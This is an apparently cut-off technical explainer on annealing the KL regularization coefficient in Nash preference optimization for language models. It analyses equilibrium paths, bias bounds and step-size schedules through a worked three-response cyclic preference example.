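# Annealing the KL regularization strength in Nash preference optimization

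## What is the KL coefficient in a preference game, and why lower it during training?

Nash preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Nash methods drop the score and treat training as a game between two policies. A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

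Most of these methods also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the regularization coefficient τ sets its weight. A positive τ stabilizes training, but training then converges to the solution of a modified game. Annealing means lowering τ during training while μ stays fixed, in the hope of keeping training stable early on and still reaching the solution of the original game.

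### The game and its equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) formulated both the game and its penalized version. The preference model P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x, and P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) sum to one. The win rate P(π ≻ π′) is the average of this probability over prompts and over the responses that policies π and π′ produce. Each player picks a policy and receives its win rate against the other player's policy.

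A true equilibrium π⋆ is a policy with the best possible worst-case win rate. A rival can always tie by copying π⋆, so the worst-case win rate cannot exceed 1/2, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem some policy achieves 1/2. Hence P(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every π. These win rates are computed from the preference model, so the guarantee holds for human judgments only as far as the model fits them.

If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. But preferences across a population can form a cycle, which no single score can represent, even when each person ranks the responses consistently. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of person, who rank three responses as (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

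A slightly lopsided cycle makes a better test case, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, supply one. There is one prompt and three responses. Response b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. To find the equilibrium, note that no response can win more than half the time against π⋆, while π⋆ wins exactly half the time against itself. So every response that π⋆ uses must win exactly half the time against it. Measuring each match by its distance from an even contest, and writing p for the equilibrium probabilities:

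- for a: −0.4 p(b) + 0.3 p(c) = 0
- for b: 0.4 p(a) − 0.4 p(c) = 0
- for c: −0.3 p(a) + 0.4 p(b) = 0

The equation for b gives p(a) = p(c), and the equation for c gives p(b) = ¾ p(a). Since the three probabilities sum to one, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so b has the lowest probability because the margin between a and c is the smallest.

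The duality gap is the usual measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is zero at a true equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines it in a form that, for this game, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same policy. When both players use π, the gap is twice the best rival's win rate against π, minus one. A policy that always answers a has a gap of 0.8, because b beats it 90% of the time. The uniform policy has a gap of about 0.067, because its best rival, which always answers c, wins 53.3% of the time.

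### Why plain mirror descent circles

Mirror descent is a standard learning rule for such games. With the KL divergence as its measure of distance it also goes by the name multiplicative weights, and one update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)),

where η is the step size. Responses that do well against the current policy gain probability. Liu and colleagues start their runs from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Against that policy a wins 39% of the time, b 46% and c 64%, so probability flows to c. Once c is common, a does best, because a beats c. Then b does best, then c again.

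It would be natural to expect this chase to spiral inwards. It does not, and a short calculation shows why. Define KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero only when p and q coincide. One update changes the distance KL(π⋆, πₜ) by

log Σ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) − η P(π⋆ ≻ πₜ).

In the three-response game, the subtracted term is always η/2 because every response ties with π⋆. Because πₜ wins half the time against itself, Jensen's inequality makes the logarithm at least η/2. The distance to the equilibrium therefore never falls, and it grows whenever the responses have unequal win rates against πₜ. With η = 1, the first update from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) raises the distance from 0.122 to 0.127.

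Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved the general version by tracking a quantity of this kind. In a game whose equilibrium uses every option, multiplicative weights with a small constant step size drift to the boundary, where at least one option has almost no probability at any given time. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently found the same drift away from equilibrium. Shrinking the step size does not solve the problem, because the strategies keep circling even in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the drift disappears. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that in this limit almost every trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point.

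The average of all the policies in a run behaves much better. Each policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so mirror descent's low regret means that no single response would have won much more than half the time against the sequence of policies. A response's win rate against the average policy equals its average win rate against the individual policies, so no response beats the average policy by much. Cheung credits this argument to Freund and Schapire and adds that the error shrinks with the length of the run only if the step size suits that length. With a constant step size, Freund and Schapire's bound leaves an error proportional to the step size.

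This is the difference between average-iterate convergence and last-iterate convergence, in which the policy produced by the final update approaches the equilibrium. The difference hardly matters for a small matrix game, where averaging a few vectors takes little computation, but it matters a great deal for language models. Sampling from the average policy means picking a past checkpoint at random for each response. Liu and colleagues point out that this requires serving all the models at once, and they know of no implementation.

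Averaging the networks' weights takes little compute, but the resulting model may not match the average policy, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Munos and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested weight averaging on a summarization task, with a larger language model as judge. At one averaging rate, the weight-averaged model beat the final policy of the same run 66% of the time. At another, it won 48% of the time, which is within sampling error of a tie. Weight averaging can therefore help in practice, but these comparisons do not establish that it finds the equilibrium.

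### What the penalty changes

The regularized game of Munos and colleagues replaces the win rate with

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

The first player's payoff falls with its own KL divergence from μ and rises with the second player's, so the game stays symmetric. For language models, the KL terms are averages over prompts. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and settled on 0.008. At that value, a divergence of 10 from μ lowers a policy's payoff by 0.08, equivalent to eight percentage points of win rate.

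They argue for the penalty on the grounds that a preference model is more accurate on responses like those μ produces, and that one may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe. They don't give convergence as a reason, so both concerns would still apply when lowering τ, even if the convergence problem were solved another way.

The penalty also changes the mathematics. For any τ above zero, the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, as Munos and colleagues prove. At that equilibrium, which can be called π_τ, each player's policy is the best reply to itself, and the best reply has a closed form:

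π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_τ) / τ).

Economists call this kind of solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which better options get more probability but never all of it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same term for the preference game.

The formula also shows where the bias comes from. Suppose π_τ were the true equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Every response would then win exactly half the time, the exponential would be the same for all three, and the right-hand side would collapse to μ. So in this game the regularized equilibrium equals the true one only if the reference policy was already there. (The size of the error depends on τ and on μ.)

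In exchange, the circling stops. Mirror descent on the regularized game becomes

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)),

so each update also moves the log-probabilities a fraction ητ of the way back to those of μ. In the limit of small steps, the calculation that earlier gave a constant distance to π⋆ now gives a distance to π_τ that shrinks at a relative rate of at least τ. The win-rate terms cancel as before, and what remains comes entirely from the penalty.

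Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the three-response game. Plain mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly fits the policy to fresh preference pairs, did worse, jumping between policies that gave nearly all their probability to one response. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), Zhang and colleagues' method for solving the regularized game, converged, but not to the unregularized game's equilibrium of (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). The policy it reached lacks the 50% guarantee, because some rival beats it more than half the time in the unregularized game.

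### The trade-off behind annealing

Raising τ therefore speeds up convergence but worsens the target. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off and illustrate it with runs at different regularization strengths. Setting τ to zero doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the pull that damps the circling. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) that their algorithm needs a positive coefficient to converge, and that without one its simplest version, projected gradient descent-ascent, cycles or diverges.

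As a compromise, annealing starts with a large τ, lets the policy get close to the regularized equilibrium, then lowers τ so that the policy can follow the equilibrium as it moves towards the true one. This is difficult because the equilibrium keeps moving while the force pulling the policy towards it gets weaker, so success depends heavily on the schedule. Alternatives include keeping τ positive while moving the reference policy, and the optimistic form of multiplicative weights that *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) analyses without any regularizer.

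### τ is not the step size or the learning rate

Two different KL terms appear in these algorithms, and papers call both of them regularization. The update of Sokota and colleagues has them side by side. In the notation of the preference game, the next policy maximizes

P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The τ term pulls each update towards the fixed reference policy. The 1/η term pulls it towards the current policy, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Once the policy stops moving, the 1/η term has no further effect but the τ term still does, so only τ shifts the equilibrium. The "regularized learning" that Mertikopoulos and colleagues found to cycle has only the 1/η term, so their result does not contradict the stabilizing effect of τ.

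The optimizer's learning rate is also a separate number, which controls how far the network's weights move in one gradient step. The training loop takes these steps to approximate a single update of the kind above. In their language-model runs, Liu and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, with 1/η at 0.002 or 0.01.

Papers use different symbols for the KL coefficient. Sokota and colleagues write α for τ, as do Wang and colleagues, while *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) writes β. Munos and colleagues use β for the weight on μ in the mixed policy that serves as the training opponent. They suggest letting this β decay to zero as future work, which is easy to misread as a proposal to anneal the KL penalty. In their convergence theorem, the mixing weight equals ητ and decays because η decays while τ stays constant. The annealed schedule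 that Wang and colleagues use is for the step size.

Some experiments change τ and η together. Liu and colleagues compare INPO runs with "small" and "large" regularization, where the labels refer to 1/η. They hold the product ητ at one third, so raising 1/η fivefold also raises τ fivefold, from about 0.0007 to about 0.003. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a weaker pull towards μ from the effect of longer steps.

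## Where does the regularized equilibrium go as the coefficient falls to zero?

Each positive τ has its own regularized equilibrium π_τ, so lowering τ traces out the path of policies that annealing tries to follow. The formula for π_τ multiplies each μ(y) by exp(P(y ≻ π_τ) / τ) and normalizes. When τ is very large, this exponential is almost the same for every response, so π_τ is almost μ. As τ shrinks, differences in win rate affect the policy more, and it moves away from μ. The equilibrium condition determines how good the policies on the path are and where the path ends, regardless of the training algorithm.

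### Quantal response equilibrium, the older form of the idea

Game theorists already knew the path that the regularized equilibrium follows as the coefficient falls from work on the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In the usual (logit) version, as Sokota and colleagues define it, each player maximizes a weighted combination of its expected payoff and the entropy of its policy. An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, up to a constant. In a preference game, μ replaces the uniform policy.

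Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, compute equilibria by following the path of the regularized equilibrium as the coefficient, which they call the temperature, falls. They start at the uniform policy, the equilibrium at infinite temperature, then alternate between lowering the temperature and solving again. They rely on McKelvey and Palfrey's proof that such a path exists and that in almost all games it leads to one particular Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium.

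In general games the path can double back, and Gemp and colleagues cite Turocy's observation that a solver may have to raise the temperature for a while to stay on it. A preference game has only one equilibrium at each τ, so its path cannot double back, since it would then pass through two different policies at the same τ. The same uniqueness holds for the zero-sum networked games in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026), even where the unpenalized game has several equilibria.

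### How much can a rival win?

Stopping at a positive τ costs the 50% guarantee, and the equilibrium condition limits how much of it. In the regularized game of Munos and colleagues, π_τ ties with itself, and no rival π′ can do better than a tie against it:

P(π′ ≻ π_τ) − τ KL(π′, μ) + τ KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ 1/2.

Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π′ ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ [KL(π′, μ) − KL(π_τ, μ)] ≤ 1/2 + τ KL(π′, μ).

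So a rival's win rate against the regularized equilibrium can exceed 50% by at most τ times the rival's KL divergence from μ. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) states that the equilibrium wins at least half the time "if the KL divergence terms are negligible". When they are not, this bound limits how far its win rate can fall below half.

There is also an exact version. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the equilibrium condition in terms of logits, the log-probabilities up to a constant: the equilibrium's logits are those of μ plus each response's win rate divided by τ. Averaging that equation over π′ and over π_τ and subtracting gives

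P(π′ ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π′, μ) − KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(π′, π_τ)].

The extra term measures how far the rival is from π_τ itself. The simple bound is loose when that distance is large.

*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) proves a similar bound for entropy penalties. Dropping the penalty changes the value of the game at equilibrium by at most τ log|A| in one direction and τ log|B| in the other, where |A| and |B| count the two players' actions. The same limits apply to the worst-case value of any fixed policy. This agrees with the KL bound, since a policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy is at most log|A|.

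In a board game or a small matrix game, log|A| is modest, but for text it is much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so log|A| is about 1,080. At τ = 0.01, the bound would allow a rival's win rate to exceed 0.5 by more than 10, although the largest possible excess is 0.5.

Measuring divergence from a trained reference policy helps, though less than one might hope. A rival that always gives the same answer y has a divergence of log(1/μ(y)). If μ picks each of 100 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 37%, the whole answer has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound on that rival's advantage is then 100τ, which provides a guarantee only when τ is below 0.005. Neither τ = 0.01 nor the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used is small enough, and guaranteeing that this rival wins at most 51% of the time requires τ = 0.0001.

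This is more than slack in the inequality. Suppose y beats every other response 90% of the time, the others all tie with one another, and μ(y) is e⁻¹⁰⁰. The true equilibrium puts all its probability on y. In the regularized game, the log-odds of y against everything else are −100 + 0.4/τ. At τ = 0.01 that is −60, so the regularized equilibrium puts almost no probability on y, even though y beats it 90% of the time.

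The guarantee is much better against rivals that stay close to μ. A rival that samples from μ and keeps only a favoured 1% of the responses has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6, so at τ = 0.01 it can win at most 54.6% of the time. A small fixed τ therefore protects against rivals that select among μ's plausible answers, but it may offer no protection against a rival with a good answer that μ would hardly ever produce.

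### The true equilibrium at the end of the path

Put a true equilibrium π⋆ in the place of the rival. It wins at least half the time against anything, so the bracket in the exact formula cannot be negative, and

KL(π_τ, μ) + KL(π⋆, π_τ) ≤ KL(π⋆, μ).

The regularized equilibrium is therefore no further from μ than any true equilibrium is, and it is at least as close to π⋆ as μ is.

If there are finitely many responses and μ gives each of them some probability, π_τ converges to the true equilibrium closest to μ in KL divergence as τ goes to zero. A response y wins against π_τ with probability at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)), which falls to 1/2, so no response beats a limit of π_τ more than half the time, and any limit is a true equilibrium. Since KL(π_τ‖μ) ≤ KL(π*‖μ) for every true equilibrium π*, any limit is also at least as close to μ as every other equilibrium. Only one equilibrium can be closest,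 because the true equilibria form a convex set and KL is strictly convex in its first argument.

*A regularized variance-reduced modified extragradient method for stochastic hierarchical games* (Cui, Shanbhag and Staudigl, 2024) lists the corresponding results for a squared-distance penalty and describes them as well known. The regularized solution is unique, its norm never exceeds that of any true solution, and it converges to the true solution with the smallest norm as the coefficient falls to zero. In the KL version, μ takes the place of the origin as the reference point.

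If the unregularized game has only one equilibrium, the limit does not depend on μ. However, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* states that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. This happens easily when responses are interchangeable. Suppose the third response in the running example comes in two wordings that win equally often against everything. Any split of its 4/11 between the wordings is then an equilibrium. At every τ, the formula for π_τ keeps the two wordings in the ratio that μ gives them, so if μ prefers the first wording two to one, the path ends at 8/33 and 4/33. Annealing therefore resolves ties between responses according to the reference policy, which preserves a little of the penalty's original purpose.

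The same paper shows that if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, optimistic multiplicative weights run without a penalty can only converge to the equilibrium closest in KL to its starting policy. When that starting policy is μ, this is the same equilibrium that annealing approaches.

### The path in the three-response game

The running example, in which b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, shows how the path behaves. Its reference policy is μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the starting point that Liu and colleagues used.

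Near the end of the path, π_τ is approximately π⋆ + τd for some direction d. The exact formula gives each response's win rate against π_τ to first order:

P(y ≻ π_τ) ≈ 1/2 + τ [log(π⋆(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π⋆, μ)].

The brackets come to 0.476 for a, −0.728 for b and 0.070 for c. The direction d has to produce those win rates through the margins of the game:

- for a: −0.4 d(b) + 0.3 d(c) = 0.476
- for b: 0.4 d(a) − 0.4 d(c) = −0.728
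- for c: −0.3 d(a) + 0.4 d(b) = 0.070

The entries of d must also sum to zero, which gives d = (−0.73, −0.37, 1.09). The best reply for small τ is a, with a win rate of about 0.5 + 0.48τ.

Solving the equilibrium equation numerically gives the actual path:

| τ | π_τ (a, b, c) | Best reply | Its win rate | KL(π_τ, μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.2000, 0.5000, 0.3000) | c | 0.640 | 0 |
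| 1 | (0.1845, 0.4712, 0.3443) | c | 0.633 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | (0.2749, 0.2797, 0.4454) | c | 0.529 | 0.1010 |
| 0.01 | (0.3560, 0.2695, 0.3745) | a | 0.5045 | 0.1218 |
| limit 0 | (0.3636, 0.2727, 0.3636) | all tie | 0.500 | 0.1220 |

The approximation is good at τ = 0.01, where it predicts the policy (0.3564, 0.2690, 0.3746) and a best reply that wins 50.48% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it is poor. It predicts that the best reply is a, with a win rate of 54.8%, but the best reply is actually c, with a win rate of 52.9%. That win rate is hardly an improvement on the 53.3% for the uniform policy. The general bound is even looser than the approximation, since at τ = 0.1 it only limits the win rate of a rival that always answers c to 62%.

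The regularized equilibrium has less b and more c than the true equilibrium π⋆, even though μ has more b and less c. At π⋆ all responses tie, so the penalty alone would draw probability towards b. For the policy to stay put, b must lose often enough to cancel that pull, and b loses more often when c, which beats it, is more common.

The path leaves π⋆ along a contour of equal KL divergence from μ. The first-order change in the divergence is the sum of d(y) log(π⋆(y)/μ(y)), which equals the payoff of d against itself and is therefore zero in a symmetric game. Consistent with this, the policy moves by about a percentage point in c between the last two rows of the table, while the divergence changes by 0.0002. Pushing a regularized equilibrium further from μ therefore cannot undo the bias. At τ = 0.01, it would raise c, which is already too high.

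### Where the path moves quickly

Writing the exact formula for two coefficients τ₁ > τ₂, with equilibria π₁ and π₂, and adding the two lines makes the win rates cancel:

τ₁ KL(π₂, π₁) + τ₂ KL(π₁, π₂) = (τ₁ − τ₂) [KL(π₂, μ) − KL(π₁, μ)].

The left side is never negative, so the path only moves away from μ as τ falls. The equation also limits each move, since KL(π₂, π₁) is at most the relative cut in τ, (τ₁ − τ₂)/τ₁, times the increase in divergence from μ. Cui and colleagues have a similar limit for their squared penalty, which also depends on the relative change in the coefficient. A cut from 0.02 to 0.01 can therefore matter as much as one from 0.2 to 0.1. The next section covers how fast an algorithm can follow the path.

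In the three-response game, all the increases together come to 0.122, so the path is short. For text, the total may be a hundred or more, and much of it can come over a small change in τ. For example, the earlier response with reference probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, which beats everything else 90% of the time, has log-odds of −100 + 0.4/τ, which cross zero at τ = 0.004. Its equilibrium probability is 0.8% at τ = 0.0042 and 99.5% at τ = 0.0038. The policy could therefore show no visible change for most of a schedule, while τ is above 0.005, and then need to change almost completely within a 10% cut in τ.

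Near-ties delay the movement in a similar way, because the equilibrium depends on the margins and τ only through their ratio. If every margin in the three-response game were ten times smaller, so that the winners won 54%, 54% and 53% of the time, π_τ at τ = 0.01 would equal the current π_τ at τ = 0.1. With only two responses, equally likely under μ, and a 50.1% win rate for the better one, the equilibrium gives the better one 52% at τ = 0.01, 73% at 0.001 and over 99.99% at 0.0001. The policy is far from the true equilibrium for most of that range, but no rival can beat it more than 50.1% of the time. Near-ties therefore mostly cause a large distance from π⋆ rather than a large duality gap.

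If the true equilibrium gives a response zero probability, that response's log-probability diverges as τ falls to zero. Suppose the response loses to the rest of the equilibrium by a margin m. Its probability shrinks quickly, roughly like μ(y) · exp(−m/τ), so the policy itself soon settles. But its log-probability is about m/τ below the reference value, and this gap doubles each time τ halves. With a margin of 0.4, the gap is about 40 at τ = 0.01 and 80 at τ = 0.005. The first-order calculation above also fails in this case, because log π⋆(y) is minus infinity.

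For a language model, this analysis applies to each prompt separately, because each prompt has its own game and its own μ. The same τ may be small for a prompt with short answers and clear preferences but large for one with long answers and nearly even preferences.

A response with a reference probability of exactly zero has probability zero everywhere on the path, whatever its win rate, because the formula for π_τ multiplies by μ(y). The bound on a rival that uses it is infinite. Liu and colleagues define the game only over policies within the support of the initial model. The path then ends at an equilibrium among those policies, which a response outside that support may beat. A language model's softmax does give every string a positive probability, but a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ will not turn up in any realistic number of samples, so a training run that learns only from sampled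 responses gets no evidence that it wins.

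## How fast can the coefficient fall before the policy loses track?

As τ falls, the regularized equilibria approach a true equilibrium, but a training run has to follow them with a finite number of updates. The tracking error, KL(π_τ, πₜ), measures how far the current policy πₜ is from the regularized equilibrium π_τ for the current τ. Lowering τ increases this error by moving the equilibrium and by weakening the pull towards it.

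### The error at a fixed coefficient

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, has a simple bound on this error. Each update first mixes the current policy with the reference policy, then takes a mirror-descent step against the mixture:

πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ^μ)).

The only difference from plain mirror descent on the regularized game is the opponent, which is the mixture πₜ^μ rather than πₜ. Munos and colleagues prove that

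KL(π_τ, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, πₜ) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ητ comes from mixing with μ, and the 2η² term comes from the finite step size. The win-rate and penalty terms in the proof sum to η times the amount by which π_τ falls short of a tie with the mixture in the regularized game. This amount is never positive because π_τ is the equilibrium, so these terms cannot increase the error.

With a constant step size η, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. To bring it to zero, Munos and colleagues shrink the step as η = 2/(τ(t+2)), which gives an error of at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T updates. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 therefore takes about 80 updates at τ = 1, 8,000 at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01.

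These counts are pessimistic. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to win rates between 0 and 1 replaces 2η² with η²/8, and the same induction then requires one-sixteenth as many updates (5, 500 and 50,000). But the count still grows a hundredfold for each tenfold cut in τ.

However, an error of 0.1 is fairly large. By Pinsker's inequality, it allows a response's win rate against the policy to differ from its win rate against π_τ by up to 22 percentage points. In the three-response game, μ itself is only 0.122 from the true equilibrium. Guaranteeing win rates to within one percentage point requires an error of 0.0002, which takes 500 times as many updates.

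This step schedule has another drawback for annealing. Its first step size is η = 1/τ, which makes 1 − ητ zero, so the mixture is just μ and the update discards the current policy. Restarting the schedule each time τ fell would therefore erase the earlier training, so annealing needs smaller steps that preserve what the policy has learned.

### When the target moves

Suppose that τ falls after an update and the regularized equilibrium moves from π₁ to π₂. Expanding the logarithms gives the change in the tracking error exactly:

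D = KL(π₂, π₁) + Σ [π₂(y) − π₁(y)] log(π₁(y)/πₜ₊₁(y)).

Writing Eₜ for the tracking error, the full recursion is

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηₜτₜ) Eₜ + 2ηₜ² + Dₜ.

For small cuts, KL(π₂, π₁) is second-order and the sum dominates D. The sum depends on how far the target moves and on how much the policy's log-probabilities differ from the target's. If the run starts at μ, that difference grows no faster than 1/τ. Each update multiplies the spread of log(πₜ/μ) by 1 − ητ and then adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ. The formula for π_τ puts the same limit on the spread of log(π_τ/μ).

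We can write D as a sensitivity times the change in τ. If the path moves at a bounded speed, the sensitivity grows at most like 1/τ. If every response also keeps a substantial probability in both policies, the sensitivity stays bounded. The three-response game meets both conditions near the end of its path, where cutting τ by 1% from 0.01 moves the probability of c by about 0.01 percentage points.

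The path can move much faster before it settles. For example, the response with reference probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ takes over almost completely within a 10% cut in τ. A schedule that works for one prompt may therefore be far too fast for another.

Ahmadi and Shanbhag (2018), in *On the resolution of misspecified convex optimization and monotone variational inequality problems*, use a general lemma that settles when such a recursion converges. If each update multiplies a non-negative error by q and adds at most α, the error goes to zero provided that the sum of 1 − q diverges and α/(1 − q) goes to zero. Here 1 − q is ητ, so with a sensitivity that grows like 1/τ, three conditions suffice:

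- The sum of ητ over all updates diverges, so the pull never runs out.
- η/τ goes to zero, so the error from finite steps vanishes.
- |Δτ|/(ητ²) goes to zero, where Δτ is the change in τ per update, so the target moves slowly enough to follow.

### The same limits in Tikhonov regularization

Almost the same conditions appear in optimization theory for iterative Tikhonov regularization, which adds a shrinking squared-distance penalty to a monotone variational inequality. Solving a variational inequality means finding a point x in a set X such that (y − x)ᵀF(x) ≥ 0 for every y in X. For the preference game, x is a policy and F(x) is the vector of each response's win rate against x, negated, so the inequality means that no rival gains by deviating. "Monotone" means that (x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) is never negative. In a preference game it is exactly zero, so nothing damps the circling of plain mirror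 descent.

The iterative method takes one projected step on F(x) + τx, where τ is the regularization coefficient, then lowers τ without first solving the regularized problem. For step size η, Ahmadi and Shanbhag require that the sum of ητ diverges, that |Δτ|/(ητ²) goes to zero, and that η is at most τ/(L + τ)², where L bounds how quickly F changes. They mainly study problems in which the algorithm must also learn an unknown parameter. When the parameter is known, the extra terms disappear.

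Their proof follows the same steps as the recursion above. When τ changes by Δτ, the regularized solution moves by at most M|Δτ|/τ, where M is the largest norm of any point in X. Its sensitivity to τ is therefore at most proportional to 1/τ along the whole path. The KL version has no such general bound, because the slope of the KL penalty is unbounded near zero probability.

The condition on η/τ is also weaker, since the ratio only has to stay below a limit. With exact payoffs, the regularized solution π_τ is a fixed point of the projected step, so the step can shrink the error without adding any. π_τ is not a fixed point of Nash-MD, which measures win rates against a mixture that differs from the policy, and this leaves an error that goes away only as η shrinks.

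Sampling has a similar effect. Estimating win rates from a limited number of responses adds noise to each update, and the squared noise contributes another term proportional to η². The error then levels off near a multiple of η/τ, even if the update rule would converge with exact win rates. For language models, η/τ must therefore go to zero for the tracking error to vanish.

For power-law schedules, Ahmadi and Shanbhag show that η proportional to t^−a and τ = t^−b satisfy their conditions when 0 < b < a < 1 and a + b < 1. These inequalities require τ to fall more slowly than 1/√t.

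### What happens when a condition fails

If the sum of ητ is finite, some of the initial error may never go away. For example, suppose two wordings of the same response have equal win rates. Each update then multiplies the gap between the policy's log-odds and those of μ by 1 − ητ. If μ gives the first wording odds of two to one, the policy starts at even odds, and both η and τ equal 1/t from t = 2 onwards, the product of all the factors 1 − 1/t² is 1/2. Half the gap therefore never closes, and the policy's odds approach √2 to one. This doesn't affect the win rate because the wordings are tied, but when preferences form a cycle, the remaining error leaves a policy that some other policy beats.

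If η is too large relative to τ, the regularized equilibrium stops attracting the policy. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, each plain mirror-descent update shrinks a small deviation by the fraction ητ while also pushing it sideways by η times 0.209, a number set by the margins. The squared length of the deviation changes by the factor

(1 − ητ)² + (0.209η)².

At η = 0.2, this factor exceeds 1 once τ falls below about 0.0044. At τ = 0.002, deviations double roughly every 1,470 updates, until the linear approximation no longer holds. Lowering τ alone from 0.01 to 0.002 would therefore make a converging run start to spiral outwards.

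Lowering τ too quickly has a less dramatic effect. The policy falls behind and then catches up slowly, because the contraction weakens as τ falls. With η = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the guaranteed contraction halves the tracking error in about 6,900 updates. If τ drops to 0.001 before the policy has caught up, halving the same error at the guaranteed rate takes about 693,000 updates.

The step size η also limits how fast a very unlikely response can gain probability, whatever the schedule for τ. The response with reference probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ has a win-rate advantage of 0.4 over the alternatives, so one update raises its log-odds by at most 0.4η. At η = 0.004, raising its log-odds from −100 to 0 takes at least 62,500 updates, even with no KL penalty.

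### Choosing the two rates together

A heuristic calculation suggests the best power-law schedule. Let η = t^−a and τ = t^−b, ignore constants, and assume the tracking error settles where the pull balances the two terms that increase it. The step-size term then contributes η/τ = t^−(a−b). The change in τ per update is about t^−(1+b), so with a sensitivity of 1/τ, the moving target contributes t^−(1−a−b).

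The duality gap has one part from the bias of the regularized equilibrium, which is proportional to τ near the end of the path, and another from the tracking error. By Pinsker's inequality, the second part is proportional to the square root of the tracking error. All the contributions shrink at the same speed when

b = (a − b)/2 = (1 − a − b)/2,

which gives a = 1/2 and b = 1/6. If the sensitivity is bounded, the moving target contributes only t^−(1−a), and the balance becomes a = 3/5 and b = 1/5.

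Both choices satisfy the three conditions, but they converge very slowly. The duality gap shrinks like t^(−1/6) or t^(−1/5), so making it ten times smaller takes a million or a hundred thousand times as many updates, respectively.

The calculation may be too pessimistic for games like the three-response example. When the policy is close to a target that gives every response positive probability, the log-probabilities of the policy and target are also close, so the sum in D shrinks along with the tracking error. The moving target then adds an amount proportional to |Δτ|√E rather than |Δτ|. Repeating the balance gives a = 3/4 and b = 1/4, with a duality gap of order t^(−1/4). This choice lies on the boundary a + b = 1, where the constants in front of η and τ determine whether the pull is strong enough. None of these calculations proves convergence, and a theorem with an explicit decay schedule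 needs a more careful treatment of the constants and of responses whose probability goes to zero.

### Optimistic updates allow longer steps

The plain update has to use small steps because it reacts to win rates that are already out of date. By the time the policy has moved, its opponent, which is the same policy, has moved too. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, start from an idealized update that uses the opponent's next policy instead:

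πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)).

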